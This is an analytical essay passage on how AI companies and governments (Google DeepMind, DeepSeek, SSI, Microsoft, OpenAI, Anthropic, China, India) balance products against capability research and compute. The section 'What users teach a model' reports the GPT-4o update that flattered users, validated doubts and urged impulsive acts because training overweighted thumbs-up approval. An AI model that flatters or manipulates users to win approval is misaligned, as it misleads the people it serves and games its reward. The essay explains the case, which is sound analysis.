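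In practice, DeepMind worked on applications while it was still trying to build general intelligence. It released AlphaFold and weather models, and in 2021 Alphabet set up a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to use AI to discover drugs. Five months after ChatGPT launched, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Although Alphabet could afford to fund research without waiting for products, the combined laboratory worked on both and built the Gemini models. Google now uses these models in its search engine, office software and phones, and more than a billion people used the Gemini app each month by August 2026, according to Sacra.

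Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr, he said AI was still at a stage for technical innovation rather than applications. He wanted DeepSeek to work on the underlying models and let other companies build products on them.

DeepSeek nevertheless released a chatbot, which became extremely popular in January 2025. Soon afterwards it reported that renting the roughly 1,800 chips that served its users would have cost about $87,000 a day, while charging full price for every answer would have brought in about $562,000 a day, more than six times as much. It earned far less than that, partly because its app and website were free. A company can have a product with a large potential r and choose not to collect most of the money.

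Safe Superintelligence (SSI) went furthest in avoiding products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, helped start it in 2024 and planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no products along the way. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion. According to The Decoder, Sutskever argued that SSI had less compute than the big companies but could use all of it for pure research instead of commercial products.

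Sutskever's argument was stronger when he made it than it is now. More than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, so it spent more on research computing in those six months than SSI had raised since its founding. By then, revenue from Anthropic's products was funding far more research than the products displaced. Sutskever can still answer that the next advance depends on ideas rather than size. He thinks the supply of training text is running out and that researchers must find ways for models to learn from fewer examples, as people do.

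Sutskever had partly reconsidered the plan by November 2025. Marketing AI Institute quotes him saying that "even in the straight shot scenario", there would be a gradual release. He thought people might need to see powerful AI before they and their governments took it seriously. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that planes and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. These are reasons to release a system so that society and its developers can learn from it, but not to spend years selling less capable products first. He still saw advantages in staying out of that competition.

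### How Microsoft came to build general models

At first glance, Microsoft seems to be giving up on narrow AI. When Mustafa Suleyman launched its superintelligence team in November 2025, he favoured systems for particular fields, which he expected to be easier to control. Seven months later, Suleyman (2026) announced seven new models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. The best known, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model that can write software and solve mathematical problems.

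MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* emphasises that Microsoft trained the model from scratch on data with traceable origins, without copying another company's model. In blind comparisons, people preferred its answers to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

The "hill-climbing machine" in the title is the organisation that builds the models. According to the technical report's abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *Microsoft AI builds a "hill-climbing" machine* (2026), progress comes from the ability to keep improving models rather than from any single one. The abstract describes reinforcement learning with long, "log-linear" improvement, meaning that performance rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If one step up takes ten times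 as much compute, the next takes a hundred times the original amount. A company that chooses this route needs a lot of money or a lot of customers.

Suleyman presented the models as first steps and called "Humanist Superintelligence" the ultimate goal. He expected the compute behind frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. He still wanted these systems to remain tools under human control, but he no longer relied mainly on keeping them narrow to ensure that.

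Several of the other models do have narrow uses. One transcribes speech in 43 languages, another produces speech, and a third makes and edits images. MAI-Code-1-Flash is a small model for Microsoft's programming tools. The Stack reports that five of the seven were updates of existing Microsoft models.

Microsoft is also developing models for particular fields. It is working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on a health model meant to reach a level "today's general-purpose systems simply cannot match". The clinic will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. Microsoft has tuned another model for Excel, which it says matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at up to ten times the efficiency. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* links to a later model for cybersecurity.

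One explanation for this is that products with a narrow purpose can need general abilities. An AI assistant for doctors has to read untidy notes, understand what a patient is worried about and explain a treatment, and a model trained only on medical measurements could do none of these things. The Excel model similarly has to understand what a user wants. MAI-DxO also fits this explanation, since its diagnostic ability came mostly from the general model inside it. But not every product needs general abilities. A transcription model can be excellent at its job and do nothing else.

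The other explanation is competition. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* describes Microsoft's year-long effort to reduce its reliance on OpenAI, and The Stack interprets the launch as a decision not to become similarly reliant on Anthropic. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had also barred the company from pursuing AGI independently until October 2025. Suleyman announced the superintelligence team the week after that restriction ended.

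The needs of doctors and office workers explain why Microsoft's specialised products start with a general model, but not why the company built that model itself. It could already use OpenAI's models, and MAI-DxO worked with models from six companies. Microsoft's wish to control its costs and suppliers explains the decision to build its own much better.

The change was also smaller than it looks. Microsoft released a general text model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, before Suleyman wrote about domain-specific superintelligence, and in November he was already planning frontier models. So Microsoft never tried to do without general models. Its history is good evidence that a company that wants specialised products will probably start from a general model, but it does little to show that building specialised products leads to a general model.

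### What users teach a model

Companies can use data from products to improve the next model, but users sometimes reward behaviour that developers don't want. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

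OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signals together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

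Giving user approval more weight in the reward can make training favour flattery, even if the developer never decided to reward it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65. Training favours the flattering answer once approval counts for more than a third of the reward.

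OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. This was a weak safeguard because the training had pushed the model too far toward winning users' approval. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It also cautioned that other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed to the problem.

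The episode supports both sides of the argument about products. User feedback helped to make the model worse, but the release also revealed within days a problem that OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI then added tests for flattery and agreed to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. A laboratory without users would not have had this problem, but it might have taken much longer to learn that its tests were inadequate.

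Feedback is more useful when users can tell whether the work is good. A programmer soon finds out that a program crashes, but someone who asks for marriage advice may never know whether it was sound. Selling to programmers should therefore give an AI company better information about its models' abilities than running a popular chatbot does, though mostly on tasks with clear results.

AI companies also can't train on much of the best data. Anthropic lets ordinary users decide whether it may train on their conversations, but by default it does not train on data from its business customers, who provide most of its revenue. Microsoft advertises the same restriction. Its customers can train a model on records of their own work, and Suleyman promises that this knowledge "stays yours".

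This matters for the claim that solving practical problems builds general intelligence, because when a bank trains a private copy of a model to handle its loan applications, only that copy improves. Microsoft may still learn a reusable method for training models on office work, but the thousands of skills that its customers' copies acquire will not accumulate in one system.

### The dispute over research at OpenAI

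In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research. Ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, carried in The Irish Times, 2026).

One of those who had left was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The American Bazaar reports that Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, so that models could absorb new information without forgetting what they knew. OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources, and he reached a stand-off with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In his parting message, quoted by TechBriefly (2026), he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

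Tworek's subject was learning on the job, and Patel had named AI systems' inability to do this as a main reason to think that general intelligence was far away. If Patel was right, OpenAI was giving too few resources to the research that mattered most so that it could improve a product.

But some of the resources went to improving large language models rather than to sales, and that is capability research too. The choice was partly between a method that already worked and one that might not work for years. Competition with Google and Anthropic makes the working method more attractive, because a company that falls behind for a year may lose the customers whose money would have funded the riskier research.

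OpenAI's results since then make it hard to argue that serving a billion people had left the company unable to do important research. GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September, did very well on unfamiliar games, and another of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These successes don't show that OpenAI chose correctly, because nobody can say what Tworek would have achieved with more chips.

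Departures are also an unreliable measure of the balance between products and research, because people who lose an argument over resources are more likely to leave and to talk to journalists than those who win it. In August the head of OpenAI's revenue organisation left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the latest departures as a change in corporate focus.

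### What research does with the computing power

How much a company gives up by using chips to serve customers depends on what its researchers would have done with them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than additional compute to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

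By a rough calculation, such a training run would use only a small part of the company's budget. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ of them. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year. Even after training several models of this size, the company would have most of its research budget left for other work, such as testing ideas, producing training data and running experiments that fail.

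Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. His account partly supports Sutskever, since SSI could easily afford a $140 million training run if it already knew what to do. But finding out what to do may take thousands of experiments, and a company with large revenues can run more of them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the effect of compute from that of AI's help with research. METR had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more chips, so that they can test more ideas, and that the extra chips deserve some of the credit. The argument uses a simple model:

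pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling research compute while labour stays the same raises the pace by 37% (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up once the growth in compute is included. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact formula.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the Epoch AI researcher Josh You, reports that the company's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its research compute grew as fast, then by the formula the pace of research would rise by a factor of 1.87 with no additional labour. That is close to the doubling that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported from METR's study. The match may be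 partly a coincidence, since research may not have received a constant share of the chips and METR's measure covered only some kinds of work. Still, it suggests that money from customers may have sped up Anthropic's research about as much as its AI tools did.

The same trade-off could be used to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, have outside auditors check the figures, and move some of the chips from capability research to serving customers. In the paper's invented example, a company normally devotes 66% of its compute to making models more capable, including a little customer work that it also uses for training. Under the proposal, this share falls to 20%, while customers get 51%. Tadepalli's formula implies that research would then run at about 58% of its former pace if the number of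 researchers stayed the same.

Products would then slow progress toward general intelligence, but perhaps not for long. The company would serve more customers and might earn more, and could spend the money on chips. If its total compute grew fourfold in a year, 20% of the new total would equal 80% of the old one, which is more than the 66% it had started with. To keep progress slow, companies would therefore have to limit the amount of compute they use for capability research, as well as its share.

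## National strategies that put applications first: China and India

Governments also have to divide money, data and chips between applications and capability research. Four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and American firms are building data centres largely in the hope of reaching AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The governments of China and India talk more about improving factories, clinics and farms.

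### What China's AI Plus plan asks for

China's cabinet set out its AI Plus plan in August 2025, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The name means AI plus some other field, and the plan covers six:

| Field | Examples of what the plan wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for research, shared scientific data |
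| Industry | AI in product design and factories, farm drones |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars and household robots |
| People's livelihoods | Help with diagnosis, AI tutors |
| Governance | Disaster warnings, faster public services |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for poorer countries |

China's plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for the country to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan does not make general intelligence a goal, but it supports capability research, including work on new model designs, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. According to the plan, demand for new applications should also prompt scientific breakthroughs, which is a mild version of the path claim.

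AI Plus puts applications first, but not narrow systems. It promotes agents in finance, law, transport and other services. A related manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for factories to use three to five general models along with specialised models for every industry.

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes such plans as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and local officials who want promotion respond with projects. After a 2017 AI plan, for example, the party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put about $1.3 billion into a fund for AI companies. The Chongqing Municipal Government responded to AI Plus with *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), which aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target.

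### Whether applications are the real goal

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, mostly takes the plan at face value. China is short of money, chips and skilled people, and he expects AI Plus to be the Communist Party's largest effort to direct these resources in the coming years. Its focus on applications is therefore a good indication of what the party wants most. He accepts that the plan could be cover for a secret AGI programme, but sees no particular reason to think so.

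In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) argues that Beijing is not acting like a government racing to AGI. Such a government would probably import every advanced Nvidia chip it could get, pool the country's computing power, and keep its best models secret. Beijing has instead limited chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, left data centres to companies such as Alibaba, and promoted open-source models. Chan thinks officials doubt that current methods lead to AGI, expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first, and see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

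This is strong evidence against a crash programme but much weaker evidence against a slow one. A government that expected AGI to take fifteen years might well build up its own chip industry first, so that no foreign supplier could cut it off later.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It cites a line about general AI in the 2017 plan, President Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones", and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state support. Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later started their own programmes. It argues that applications bring growth and political support, that research on the most advanced models frees China from foreign technology, and that the two help each other.

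Much of this evidence depends on the translation of one Chinese term, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A translator's note to Zhu, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Chinese writers usually mean the second, so a city that funds "general AI" may just want more models like ChatGPT. But Chan's main example, a 2023 article in the party's newspaper, is less clear than he suggests. It describes general AI as able to generalise as people do and to solve new problems creatively, which many Americans would call AGI.

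The Jamestown Foundation also reads too much into the AI Plus targets when it treats them as a benchmark for "applied AGI". A phone with a good voice assistant could count toward the 90% target without being a general intelligence.

Both sides can quote the April 2025 meeting at which the Politburo, the party's top leadership, studied AI. AEI, an American think tank, points out that the state broadcaster used its headline to tell the country to "maintain an application-oriented approach". The Jamestown Foundation emphasises that Xi also asked for advances in basic theory and urged his colleagues to seize the advantage in AI.

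China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is newer than any of these arguments. In Euclera's translation, it encourages work on agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Its list of frontier science projects also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Xinhua, the state news agency, used the stronger English term "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

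Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major national policy document, although the 2017 AI plan had used the same Chinese term in passing. Trivium interprets the new plan's word "exploring" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that training ever larger models is the only route to more general AI. The Five-Year Plan also devotes a chapter to spreading AI and other digital technology through the economy and government.

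Sheehan and Chan are therefore probably right about Beijing's priorities, but the Jamestown Foundation is right that Beijing wants both and expects each to help the other. The Five-Year Plan describes valuable applications as "key drivers" of better models. Beijing may also care about control. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials want widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

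### Whether China can meet the targets, and how anyone would know

*China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicted that the plan would fall short. The plan was modeled on Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that helped spread mobile payments and online ordering. At that time, investors were starting an average of 238 new venture funds a year in China. By early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was down by nearly half from a year earlier.

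AI is also harder to install. A restaurant could join a delivery app quickly, but a hospital may need months or years to fit AI into its records, rules and routines. Sheehan adds that local governments, which used to pay for many such projects, have lost much of their income from selling land. He leans toward Singer's view, though he can see how China might succeed. Its richer cities still have money, its factories are close to its robot makers, and the plan gives officials political cover to experiment.

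In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited the state planning agency as saying that AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80%. Xinhua does not define this rate, so it is hard to use the figure to refute Singer. Other figures are much lower. In August, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. People's Daily Online (2026) reported that 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI in December 2025, up from 17.6% a year earlier.

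These numbers need not conflict, because they measure different things. Suppose 100 factories each have twenty stages of production, and 80 of them use AI in just one stage. The penetration rate is 80% by factory and 4% by stage. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the 70% and 90% targets applied to the whole economy or only to the six fields. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear.

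Beijing will probably be able to announce that it has met the targets, since officials gain from reporting high numbers and nobody has defined what to count. Such an announcement would not show whether AI has changed how people work. In September 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reported experts' warnings that existing projects were superficial.

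### What Chinese laboratories are trying to build

The heads of China's leading AI companies talk about AGI far more freely than Chinese officials do. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Zhipu as saying that the company exists to find out what AGI is. Moonshot's founder chose the company's name because he saw AGI as a moonshot. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself.

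Founders have reason to say such things because grand aims attract investors and researchers. But their companies do train good general models. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index in March 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the smallest on record.

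### India and the argument over large models

India has had a more open argument about whether to train large models at all. In October 2024 Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, said that the country should not try to build another large language model. He said Silicon Valley could spend billions on large models, and Indians could use the results to make small models for their own needs.

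Aravind Srinivas, head of the American AI company Perplexity, publicly disagreed in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success made training look cheaper. He wanted Indians to learn to train models as well as build on other people's. A country that only adapts foreign models depends on their owners and may never develop the skills to replace them.

The government has tried to do some of both. At Davos in January 2026, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95% of the work, and that the return on investment did not come from very large ones. The finance ministry's annual Economic Survey that month also favoured smaller models for particular applications. In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with the themes of people, planet and progress. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had focused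 on the dangers of the most advanced models.

Yet the government had also chosen a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian large language model, and Sarvam presented new models at the summit. India's spending plans seem to put less emphasis on applications than its speeches do. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, over five years. It assigns 44% to computing power, 19% to a centre for developing Indian models and about 7% to a programme for applications. Applications can also use the computing power, so the actual split is less uneven.

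The size of the budget supports Nilekani's case better than any argument about intelligence. Anthropic spent about seven times as much on compute in the first half of 2026. India could not have bought a place among the leading developers with this money, whatever it believed about the route to AGI. The strongest reply is that a country can benefit from knowing how to train models without being a leader, especially for languages that foreign companies neglect.

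### What national records can show about the path claim

China's government promotes AI applications and its companies make excellent general models, but this is weak evidence for the path claim. DeepSeek released R1, its breakthrough model, in January 2025, seven months before the AI Plus plan. R1 and its Chinese rivals also came from companies that had set out to build general models. When a country has both a campaign for AI in factories and laboratories pursuing AGI, it is hard to tell from its progress in general AI how much the factories contributed.

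Other causes are easier to identify. Brookings describes how Chinese companies, short of advanced chips, got more out of each one by methods such as storing a model's numbers less precisely. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* adds that the laboratories have reorganised around the shortage, which has taken much engineering time. Solving this practical problem produced reusable methods, but the problem was training and running general models with limited computing power, not diagnosing patients or managing a mine. American developers have also accused Chinese laboratories of training on the outputs of American models. Brookings thinks such training explains only part of the laboratories' success.

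A poor result for China would be just as hard to interpret. If its models fell further behind, supporters of the path claim could reasonably blame the shortage of chips. India's effort is too small and too recent to help test the claim.

Some Chinese officials hold a view close to the path claim. CSET, which has studied AI projects in Wuhan, describes how exposing AI to real-world challenges there supports China's progress toward general AI. Testing that idea would require data from inside companies. A developer could train two otherwise identical general models, one with factory and hospital records in its training data and one without, then compare them on unrelated tasks.

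Researchers could also use the more than 30 national pilot bases where, according to Xinhua, companies try out AI applications. Suppose that developers with access to a base improved by 12 points in a year on tests unrelated to their work there, and similar developers without access improved by 10. The bases would seem to have added 2 points. But officials may give access to the strongest companies, so the comparison would be fair only if the two groups had been improving at the same rate beforehand. The comparison would also miss the effect of the money that applications bring in. To measure that, researchers would need accounts showing how much AI Plus customers paid each developer and how much of that went into training general models.
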